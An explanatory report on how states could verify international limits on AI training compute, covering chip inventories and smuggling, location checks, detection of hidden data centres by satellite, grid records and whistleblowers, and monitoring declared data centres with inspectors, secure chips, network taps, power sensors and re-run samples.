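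Inspectors at a declared site can count the chips and compare their serial numbers with the maker's records. They can also check the count against the site's power capacity. In 2024 the cloud company CoreWeave added 197,000 GPUs, the type of chip that Nvidia sells, and 290 megawatts of capacity for its computing equipment, or about 1,470 watts for each GPU and its share of the server. At that rate, a site with 100 megawatts for computing equipment could run about 68,000 GPUs. If its owner declared 50,000, inspectors would want to know what the rest of the power was for.

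### What the public record shows

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's data to work out how much of the world's stock of AI chips outsiders could trace. They call the units "chips", but Epoch AI counts H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips is smaller.

| | H100-equivalents | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| **Made** | 20.2 million | 100% |
| **Traced to a named company** | 15.7 million | 78% |
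| **Attributed to China, with no company named** | 1.12 million | 6% |
| **Smaller and unknown owners elsewhere** | 3.36 million | 17% |
| **In facilities that Epoch AI has located** | About 3 million | 15% |

A 1 per cent error in the total count of AI chips is about 202,000 H100-equivalents, enough for two clusters of 100,000 that could each train a model using 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. Newer chips are faster, so the missing hardware might be only 80,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

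Actual errors have been larger than that. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, which inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent, according to its *Changelog*. This was an honest mistake in a public dataset, and a government with access to company records should do better. But a count that is off by a million H100-equivalents is off by enough chips to equip ten clusters of 100,000.

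The 20.2 million figure is for the end of 2025, and the stock has grown quickly since. Figures in Voronoi's *Ranked* imply that the main chip companies shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. At that pace, the total would nearly double during 2026, and by the end of the year a 1 per cent error in the count would be about 380,000 H100-equivalents.

The table also shows that more is known about who owns the chips than about where they are. Epoch AI can name the owner of 78 per cent of the stock, but the sites it has located hold only 15 per cent. The ownership figures in its *AI Chip Owners* don't cover location, and American companies often build data centres abroad. The gap between the two percentages doesn't measure concealment, because Epoch AI looked only for very large sites that it could confirm from public sources. A government could ask Microsoft or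 Google where the rest are.

The company that owns a chip may not be the one using it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from cloud companies, so a list of owners would make two of the leading AI developers appear to have almost none. In September 2026, Epoch AI began publishing separate estimates of who uses the chips (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026).

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million chips with no named owner. That would leave around a million untraced, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The bound assumes that chips with a known owner are where they should be. But a state could fill a hidden site by moving chips out of a declared one, so a verifier needs to repeat inspections as well as trace the original sales.

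### Smuggling, resale and rental

Outsiders have tried to count hidden chips before, when estimating how many were smuggled into China despite American export controls. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into the country by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, which is about 3 per cent of the world's stock and perhaps a third of China's.

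Epoch AI combined two estimates of how many AI chips had been smuggled into China. For the first, it added up public allegations about diverted or missing chips, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total to account for claims that might be false and chips that might never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that police and journalists had detected between 10 and 80 per cent. This gave about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the likely sales of each and got about 700,000. The two estimates are fairly close, but the final range is wide because each depends on a guess about unobserved activity.

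Comparing import records with inventories can reveal that chips are missing without revealing where they went. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but when Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of only about 86,000. The records don't show where the other 50,000 or so went, and nobody has proved that they reached China. In a separate case in 2026, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent them on to China.

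Inspections don't always catch smuggled servers. In written testimony to a US House committee, Gregory Allen cited a 2024 investigation by The Information, a technology news outlet, which reported that when smugglers learned inspectors were coming, they copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached them to other servers. Inspectors therefore need a way to confirm the identity of the chips inside a server without relying on its label.

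Customs records can reveal smuggling that neither the seller nor the buyer reports. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. A smuggler has reason to mislead Malaysian officials but less reason to mislead Chinese ones, because China does not ban the sale of these chips. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling, though countries' trade figures often differ for legitimate reasons. This method relies on the importing state reporting its trade honestly. China has had little reason to falsify its figures so far, but it would have a reason under an agreement that limited its own chips.

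A company can also use restricted chips by renting them in another country instead of importing them. The United States allowed most such rentals to Chinese companies until recently. Then a Commerce Department rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). An AI agreement would have to settle whether a rented chip counts towards the limit of the country that owns it, hosts it or uses it. If the agreement counted only chips on each party's own territory, A could stay within its limit and still train a forbidden model in a country that hadn't signed.

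### Checking where a chip is

A verifier can get evidence of a chip's location by timing how quickly it answers a message. A trusted server sends the message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives t milliseconds after the server sent the message, then

distance ≤ 150 × t kilometres

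because the signal has to travel both ways. A reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip smuggled there could not answer a server in Singapore in less than about 17 milliseconds. An owner can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. Several servers in different places can narrow down the area.

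MIRI's *Summary* of its research on verification warns that current chips could not stop a well-funded attacker from extracting the key. The attacker could then put the key in another machine at the approved location, which would answer on time while the real chip worked somewhere else. An owner can also disconnect a chip. The verifier would notice that the chip had stopped answering but would not know whether it was broken, in storage or training a model.

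Nvidia already has such a tool, called Fleet Intelligence. A program on the owner's servers collects data about the chips and sends it to a service that Nvidia runs. The tool also uses signal delays to judge whether a chip is where it should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It can confirm cryptographically that hardware from Nvidia's two latest generations is genuine.

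On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). It gave no deadline and did not explain exactly how audits would confirm the GPUs' location. The tool covers just over 100,000 GPUs, about a fifth as many as CoreWeave alone owned at the end of 2025.

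The US Congress may soon make such checks compulsory for exported chips. A House committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March 2026, but the bill did not require location tracking or a remote off switch, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The Commerce Department could accept periodic audits instead, and would have a year to impose a requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objected that owners could move chips before a scheduled audit and that nuclear inspectors use surprise visits for this reason. The copied serial numbers suggest that such evasion is a real risk.

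The chip industry had called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors the bill, said Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could track its chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). On 3 December, the last senator whose approval the sponsors needed agreed to include the bill in the annual defence package (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress had not passed the package by 5 December.

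The Senate has also passed a bill that would give people who report illegal chip exports 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines (*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*). Both measures would help the United States follow chips that leave the country, but they would give China no information about chips that stay in American data centres. China would also have little reason to trust location reports from a service that Nvidia runs.

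### How nuclear inspectors account for material

The IAEA has kept accounts of nuclear material for decades, mostly in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The operator of each facility lists everything it holds by type, amount, form and location. For each area and period, the agency then calculates

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the IAEA compares these accounts with its own inspections and with outside information such as news reports, trade data and scientific papers.

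To decide how large a loss matters, the agency uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a first bomb. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. The agency also sets goals for how quickly to detect a loss, based on how long it would take to turn the material into a weapon. It aims for one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium still inside spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

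Small percentage errors are a problem here too. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, its books could be wrong by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA therefore takes inventories more often at such plants and uses cameras and seals as well as measurements.

Chips are easier to count than plutonium, because they are separate objects with serial numbers and a count of them can be exact. An agreement could also set a significant quantity for chips. It would be the number needed to break the cap before the next inventory:

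chips = cap on training ÷ (speed of one chip × time between inventories)

About 32,000 H100-equivalents, each running at an effective speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, would reach a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP in the three months (7.9 × 10⁶ seconds) between inventories. That is 0.16 per cent of the stock at the end of 2025. Public estimates are far less accurate than that, so B would need to count the chips at A's sites one by one.

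Two differences make the chip calculation less reliable than the nuclear one. A stock of chips too small to break the cap before the next inventory can still break it later, so the verifier can't disregard a small loss once the period ends. The significant quantity also shrinks as training methods improve, while the amount of plutonium in a bomb has changed far more slowly. If training becomes six times as efficient each year, a significant quantity of 32,000 chips falls to about 5,300 after one year.

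Krawec examined 24 of the IAEA's tools and judged that a public database of open information about AI would be the most practical to start now, because it needs nobody's permission. She also proposed that data centres submit an inventory report listing their chips, memory, servers, networking and cooling equipment. But she rated the report's feasibility as low, since an international body would need the power to demand it. Even the IAEA lacks that power over the military stocks of the United States and China, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states.

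### What a chip count leaves open

Chips sold before an agreement are the hardest to account for. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem in South Africa, which joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 after secretly building and then dismantling six nuclear bombs. IAEA inspectors had to work out from old operating records how much enriched uranium the country had made. Even with South Africa's cooperation, the agency took about two years to be satisfied.

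In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium only once, but chemical analysis of samples showed that it had done so several times. It then refused to let inspectors visit two suspected waste sites, so the International Atomic Energy Agency could not determine how much plutonium was missing. Inspectors looking for old chips would have less evidence, because a server removed from a building leaves no chemical trace.

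A verifier would also have to account for chips reported as scrapped. When A replaces old chips, it could declare 50,000 of them scrapped but send them to a hidden site. An agreement can prevent this for later disposals by having inspectors watch the chips being destroyed, as they did with missiles under the INF Treaty. For chips reported as scrapped before the agreement, B would have only A's paperwork.

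China's own chip production is another gap. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new AI computing power in China, at least by the chips' rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Huawei's output in the last quarter of 2025 was 132,000 H100-equivalents, against Nvidia's 2.96 million worldwide. But at that rate Huawei would make more than 500,000 a year, and a 20 per cent error in counting them could miss enough for a cluster of 100,000.

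Checking memory supplies might still help. *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, an analysis by the investment firm Wing VC, argues that a shortage of Chinese-made memory limits Huawei to 250,000 to 300,000 of its leading chips in 2026. But the memory also comes from Chinese factories, so outsiders have to estimate both chip and memory output, and a government hiding chips could hide the memory too. Inspectors could solve this only by entering the factories, which China would have reason to refuse while it tries to catch up in chip-making.

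Counts of AI chips also leave out the graphics cards that people buy for games. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude them from their analysis, and MIRI considers most of them too weak to need monitoring for now. More of them could need monitoring as training methods improve and developers learn to train models on chips with slow connections between them. Shops sell these cards to millions of people, so a verifier could not realistically list the owners. It might instead look for unusually large purchases.

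Finally, a chip count can't show which models a state has. If A's spies copy the weights of B's best model, A gets the model without buying chips or training it, and can run it on chips it has already declared. Even a few copies may be enough to carry out a cyberattack or help design a weapon. MIRI thinks it may be possible to monitor every copy of a model if its developer keeps the weights secure in a few data centres. It is too late to do this once someone has stolen or published the weights.

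## Searching for undeclared data centres

Chip counts based on public data may leave around a million H100-equivalents untraced. To find out whether State A is secretly using some of them, State B has to look for undeclared data centres.

A can refuse any search that needs its consent, so national technical means, which do not need it, matter most. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes satellites, energy monitoring, financial intelligence and whistleblowers among these means.

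### Satellite images

A data centre turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, and the equipment that removes this heat makes the site recognisable from above. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and usually has rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are only economic above 5 to 10 MW. The building can be as small as 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do. A row of towers beside a small building is therefore worth investigating.

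Infrared images can also help identify data centres. The chips run day and night, so a data centre may stay within a narrow range of temperatures while nearby buildings warm up and cool down. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging promising because heat is hard to mask. But Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, and may confuse data centres with other industrial buildings.

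Aircraft and drones can photograph a building from the side and in much finer detail, but they need permission to fly over it. The Open Skies Treaty gave its members that permission from 2002, but the United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021. China never joined.

The best public evidence on how well images reveal data centres of different sizes comes from an image classifier that the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in Clymer's sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW).

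Four sites are too few to show that a classifier cannot detect small data centres. One that could recognise 40 per cent of them would still miss all four about 13 per cent of the time. A perfect score on 20 large sites can also be luck, since a classifier that misses one in ten has a 12 per cent chance of finding all 20. Researchers can only test a classifier on data centres that somebody has already located, so the results are weak evidence of how well it would find sites that a government has tried to hide.

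Searching a whole country for data centres is also harder than recognising one in a picture. If a program wrongly flagged one in every thousand ordinary buildings, and A had five million buildings of a suitable size, B's analysts would have to check 5,000 false alarms.

Epoch AI narrows its search with building permits and company statements, then buys satellite images or orders new ones to check the details. This works well for American companies that publicise their projects, but an army would not publish permits for a secret site. Epoch AI acknowledges in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that, even in the United States, some data centres do not appear in any news report, rumour or database. It adds that the many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of compute.

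### How small a site can be before it disappears

Koopmanschap and Barten combined Clymer's result with data on cooling equipment and power use to estimate where detection breaks down.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Usual cooling | What looks similar | If nobody hides it | If the state hides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **100,000** | About 100 MW | Large cooling plant | Heavy industry, large cryptocurrency mines | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but B can't rule it out |
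| **10,000** | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or water-cooled chillers | Factories, cryptocurrency mines, large hospitals | Mostly detectable | B can't rule it out |
| **1,000** | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | Much harder to detect | Unlikely to be found |
| **100** | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | Millions of commercial buildings | No distinctive appearance | Unlikely to be found |

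A site with 100 H100s fits inside a 12-metre shipping container. The middle of the table is less certain, because the figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents is based only on Clymer's study. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than researchers using public data can. They also say the effect of deliberate concealment is very uncertain.

At the effective speed assumed earlier, a hidden site with 1,000 H100s would need about eight years to exceed a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, but only a month to exceed one of 10²⁴. To enforce the lower cap, B would therefore have to find sites this small, which look like supermarkets.

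More efficient chips will make a data centre of a given computing speed harder to detect, because cameras and heat sensors respond to a site's size and power use. The limit of detection is therefore about 10 MW, whichever chips the site uses. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the number of operations chips perform per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a 10 MW site with chips three years newer than the H100 would have the computing power of about 41,000 H100s instead of 10,000, and could break a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten weeks instead of ten months.

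### Electricity records

An AI data centre draws a large, steady load around the clock, while offices and shops use much less power at night. B could look for such a load in the records of A's electricity companies, but it would need the companies' cooperation or a spy with access to the records.

Many facilities besides AI data centres draw a steady load, including aluminium smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cold stores. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW worldwide at between 335 and 1,325, and it probably missed many in China. An electricity company would see a 10 MW load, but the load alone would not show that anyone was using AI chips.

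Grid records are still useful because they don't depend on what a building looks like. If a warehouse looks normal from orbit but uses as much power as a small town, B has a reason to investigate. Economists have similarly checked China's official growth figures against its electricity consumption. But grid records won't reveal a site that generates its own power. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that on-site generation may become normal for ordinary data centres too, in which case a missing grid connection would no longer look suspicious.

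### Signals, money and spies

When thousands of chips train a model together, they exchange enormous amounts of data over cables inside the building. Koopmanschap and Barten expect little of this activity to be visible from outside, and think a careful operator could hide even that. Intercepted messages are more likely to help B by revealing what people are planning, buying or building.

Instruments that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions can help confirm that something is running underground. They have to be close to the site, so B must already know roughly where to look. They may not distinguish a data centre from other underground installations.

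A hidden data centre is also expensive. Besides chips, it needs transformers and cooling and networking equipment, and its suppliers or their banks may notice unusual orders. But legitimate companies behave secretively too, so an order from an unknown company is weak evidence of a violation. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes how Meta worked through a holding company called Wildcat LLC.

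Human sources can tell B what a building is for, which images and electricity records often don't show. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that AI will make spies more important because, although it will make technical collection cheap, it will also flood intelligence services with noise and disinformation. It also warns that A's security services could use AI to predict where B's officers will meet their sources.

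### Whistleblowers and interviews

Someone who works at a hidden site may report it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people credited with building OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. The credits probably leave out many others who could notice a violation, such as construction workers and maintenance staff.

If each of n insiders has an independent chance q of exposing the site in a given year, then

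chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If B has a 1 in 200 chance (q) of learning of the site from each insider, its overall chance of learning of it is about 76 per cent with 287 insiders and 14 per cent with 30. A government would also choose people it trusted and watch them closely, which would lower q.

AI may reduce the number of insiders who could report violations. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, cites statements by leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that AI research could be fully automated by 2028. Baker and colleagues expect a site would still need managers and maintenance staff. They also suggest training AI systems that do engineering work to report violations, but acknowledge that people could remove this behaviour.

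An agreement could make reporting easier. Baker and colleagues propose confidentially showing employees what their employer has declared, so that they can recognise false statements. Employees would also regularly meet inspectors in person, because a government could otherwise stop them from making contact. Rewards may also help. In the United States, people who report securities fraud can receive 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. Three of them shared $83 million after Merrill Lynch, an investment bank, settled a case for $415 million in 2016.

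Exposing a state's secret weapons programme is much more dangerous than reporting a bank's misconduct. In 1986 the Israeli technician Mordechai Vanunu gave a British newspaper photographs from inside Israel's nuclear weapons plant. Israeli agents kidnapped him, and he spent 18 years in prison.

Interviews can expose a violation even when nobody intends to reveal it, because people who are lying may contradict one another. But inspectors need A's consent to hold interviews, and A can coach the staff. In Iraq in 2002 and 2003, many scientists would not talk to UN inspectors without an Iraqi official or a tape recorder in the room. A could also leave the staff of a hidden site off the list of people inspectors can interview.

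B can look for experts who have disappeared from public view. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to advanced AI or chip-making, few enough for B to follow many of their careers. In 1942, for example, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that their work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. A halt in publishing is a weaker clue for AI because companies already keep much of their research secret.

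### Challenge inspections

A challenge inspection is a visit to a suspicious site, declared or not, at another party's request. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows its members to demand one anywhere on another member's territory. The inspected state may get only 12 hours' notice of the inspectors' arrival, but it can take up to 108 hours after they arrive to let them into the area they asked to see. No member has requested a challenge inspection since the convention came into force in 1997.

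At a suspected data centre, inspectors could see at once whether the building contained AI chips. A could delay them while it removed the servers, which would take much less time than dismantling a reactor. The transformers and cooling plant would be harder to remove, and inspectors could ask what they were for.

Challenge inspections only help once B has a site to inspect, so Baker and colleagues treat them as a supplement to other methods. They would be least useful if A spread its work over many small sites. Inspectors might also find undeclared chips at a declared data centre. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers chips hidden in secret rooms or in areas reported to contain none. The IAEA deals with the same risk at nuclear plants by checking a building's design during construction.

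### How states found secret weapons sites in the past

Researchers disagree about how well these methods would work. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that a combination of methods would make it highly unlikely that a state could keep a network of training sites secret. One reason for optimism is that each extra site gives B another chance to find one. If A uses 20 sites and B has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding each, B has an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the chance is only 1 per cent per site, that falls to 18 per cent.

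Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence are, but they note that hiding a site tends to increase its cost and the number of people who know about it. The Institute for Progress expects intelligence agencies to do much of the work if governments want a deal before better verification technology is ready. It wants American agencies to start looking for foreign compute now.

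The history of secret weapons sites supports both views. American satellites found a huge Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted that the radar broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Western intelligence agencies discovered Iran's Fordow enrichment plant, built inside a mountain, and watched it for several years. They exposed it in 2009, before it had enriched any uranium.

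Iraq is the strongest case for pessimism about finding undeclared sites. When the air war began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list. UN inspectors later found more than twenty. The Soviet biological weapons programme also stayed secret for 15 years, although it involved tens of thousands of people. If each of them had been as likely to talk as the simple formula above assumes, the secret would not have lasted a year.

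Syria's secret reactor was easier to find than to identify. The government began building it in about 2001. By 2006 American analysts had noticed a large building in the desert but couldn't tell what it was for. In 2007 photographs taken inside the building showed that it was a reactor, and Israel bombed it that September.

Even close monitoring of a known site may miss a new facility there. In November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a new enrichment plant that it said held 2,000 centrifuges. It had installed them in an existing building at Yongbyon, the country's best-known nuclear site, in the 19 months since it expelled foreign inspectors.

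Intelligence agencies have also reported sites that didn't exist. In 1998 American officials suspected that North Korea was building a nuclear facility under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. Inspectors who visited the next year found empty tunnels. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States relied on a defector who described mobile germ-weapon laboratories and later admitted that he had invented them. An insider's report therefore needs supporting evidence, and an AI agreement would need rules for resolving suspicions about undeclared sites.

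B can't calculate a success rate from these examples, because nobody can list the secret sites that were never found. The examples also involve facilities that took years to build. Syria's reactor was under construction for about six years before foreign governments were sure what it was. Data centres can appear much faster. In 2024 the AI company xAI installed 100,000 H100s in a disused factory in Memphis in about four months. A cluster that size could exceed a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month, so even a successful search might come too late.

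National agencies would probably do most of the searching. Baker and colleagues write that the IAEA has often learned of violations from such agencies rather than through its own work. They add that other countries could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each has a strong reason to expose the other's cheating. But a country that detects cheating may be unwilling to show its evidence if that would reveal a source.

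### What a clean search proves

The earlier calculation for a single empty search can be extended to several methods. Suppose B starts out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that A has a hidden data centre, searches with satellites, electricity records and human sources, and finds nothing. If m is the chance that all three methods would miss a site that does exist, then

remaining chance of a hidden site = 0.2m ÷ (0.2m + 0.8)

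If the methods are independent and would detect a site with probabilities of 50, 40 and 30 per cent, then m = 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the remaining chance is about 5 per cent. If the probabilities are only 15, 10 and 10 per cent, then m = 0.85 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.69, and the remaining chance is about 15 per cent, so B has learned very little from the three searches.

All these probabilities are invented, but a more serious weakness is the assumption that the methods fail independently. Wasil and colleagues compare a set of imperfect methods to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another, but this works only if the holes are in different places. A government that tries hard to hide a site from satellites will probably also hide its power use and choose its staff carefully, so a site that escapes one method is more likely to escape the others.

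To see how much this matters, suppose that one in three hidden sites would be so well concealed that none of the three methods could find it. For the other two in three, the methods have detection chances of 75, 60 and 45 per cent. Averaged over all hidden sites, these are still 50, 40 and 30 per cent. But now

m = 1/3 + 2/3 × (0.25 × 0.4 × 0.55) = 0.37

and the remaining chance of a hidden site is about 8.5 per cent instead of 5. Almost all of that comes from the well-concealed sites. More methods with the same blind spot could never bring it below 7.7 per cent, however many B added. Repeating the same search every year has the same limit. B would gain more from one method that works differently, such as tracing where the chips went after they left the factory.

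The answer also depends on what B believed at the start. After the stronger independent search, an official who began with a 50 per cent suspicion would still put the chance at about 17 per cent, while one who began at 20 per cent would put it at about 5 per cent. B's government must also decide how much doubt to accept, which no sensor can determine. War on the Rocks makes this point about the test ban talks of the early 1960s, where each side's proposed number of inspections was a political judgement rather than a seismological finding.

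## Checking what declared data centres are computing

Suppose State A declares a data centre with 100,000 H100s and reports that it spent the past year running finished models for customers. State B knows where the building is and how many chips it holds, but has to find out whether A did the work it reported and whether the chips did anything else, such as training a model above the cap. A won't accept any method that lets B copy A's model weights, training code or customers' data, so B needs evidence about the computing that doesn't include any of these.

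### Inspectors and cameras

Inspectors can count chips, look for hidden rooms and trace cables. Between visits, cameras can record anyone who removes a server or touches the monitoring equipment. Inspections and cameras both work with any chip and need no new technology. The IAEA already uses cameras that show signs of tampering, and data centres normally have their own security cameras. The inspected party reveals its building layout and equipment but not its software. Inspectors learn nothing about the computing, because a server looks the same whether it is training a model or running one.

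The other methods depend on this physical control. A sensor on a power cable is useless if A can run a second cable around it. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya) therefore proposes constantly monitoring who enters a data centre and which devices they touch, and randomly inspecting components.

### Security features inside the chips

A chip with secure boot will start only with approved system software. If A and B agreed on that software, the software could make the chip log its work and sign each entry with the chip's secret key. A signed entry could confirm that a particular model came from particular code and data, or that a particular model wrote a particular answer. A related feature, confidential computing, lets two parties combine their data in an agreed program without showing the data to each other. B could use it to test A's model without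 seeing the weights or revealing the test questions to A.

Evidence from confidential computing would be the most direct available, because it comes from the chip that did the work. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of this technology, and the UK AI Security Institute has used existing versions in a trial of confidential safety tests with Anthropic. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the research group FAR.AI, Anthropic has also committed to a prototype that signs a model's outputs so that others can trace them to its exact weights.

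But A controls the chip, and nobody has shown that these features can withstand a government. Baker and colleagues note that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly rated Intel security module. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's features of this kind. Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The two states would also have to trust each other's suppliers, because China uses Nvidia chips and the United States would be checking data centres full of Huawei ones.

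Chips could also block forbidden work. Unlike the other methods here, this would restrict chips in hidden data centres too. But whoever controlled this mechanism could switch off another country's AI, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

### Network taps

A network tap copies the data that passes through a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a design for a tap on every link between a data centre and the outside world. The tap computes hashes of the traffic, which are short codes that change if anyone alters the data and can't be used to recover it. B receives only the hashes, and A keeps the traffic. B can later choose some hashes at random and require A to produce the matching data for a confidential check. A can't substitute invented data, because it wouldn't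 match the hashes.

Each side might suspect the other of hiding messages in this system, so the device rewrites the parts of each data packet that could carry one and evens out the timing. A glass splitter on the outgoing fibre gives A a copy of everything B receives, so A can recalculate the hashes and confirm that nothing else has left. Both sides can inspect the splitter because it contains no electronics. The paper describes a design rather than a finished device, and estimates that a demonstration would cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months.

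Taps at the edge of a data centre are cheap because relatively little data crosses it. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, puts their initial cost at less than 0.01 per cent of the data centre's, or under $500,000 for a $5 billion site. The taps work with existing chips. A could still secretly train a model inside the building, but would find it hard to take the model out, or use its answers elsewhere, without leaving a record.

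A could try to get around the taps with radio, sound or signals on the power lines. Cankaya thinks it is much more realistic to hold such leaks below kilobits per second than to stop them. At one kilobit per second, leaking a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take about 250 years. But the same leak could carry about 20 words of text every second, which might be enough to use a secret model's answers.

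Taps between the chips inside the building could record the training itself. These links carry far more data, and Baker and colleagues expect that tapping all of them would require redesigning hardware next to the chips. If A encrypts the traffic, B also needs the key to analyse it.

### Power and current sensors

A sensor clamped around a power cable works with existing chips and doesn't read their data. But researchers have used measurements of this kind to work out a model's structure and even its weights, so A would want to limit how much detail leaves the data centre.

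The verifier can use the sensors to check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing. If A runs hidden work alongside its declared work, the declared work should run unnecessarily slowly, or the chips should draw more power than the declared work needs. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden computing such readings could fail to rule out. In the worst case, measured on Nvidia's older A100 chips, it was 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity, so power readings alone excluded almost nothing. It fell to 0.059 times that capacity when the verifier could also re-run the declared work under the same conditions and the agreement imposed other restrictions.

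If the lower fraction held at A's site, computing equivalent to about 5,900 of its 100,000 chips could remain unexplained. At the speed assumed earlier, that could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about five days and 10²⁶ in about 16 months. Sensors may therefore be enough to verify a high cap but not a low one, unless B can also learn something from the pattern of the readings.

### Re-running samples of declared work

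B can repeat a short piece of A's reported work on chips that B trusts. During training, A would save the model's state at regular points. The trusted chips would load one saved state, run the next few steps with the declared code and data, and compare the result with A's next saved state.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system like this, built for customers who pay a cloud company to train a model. It divides the training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model and a few training steps, and gives the customer hashes of the training states at the edges of each block. The customer picks some blocks, and a secure enclave (a protected area of an ordinary processor) re-runs them and releases only the outcome. The system worked with several public models and added little to the training time. It assumes the cloud company can't break into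 the enclave, which is a less safe assumption about a government.

B needs to re-run only a small sample. If a share q of A's records is false and B checks n records at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, the same formula used earlier for insiders at a hidden site.

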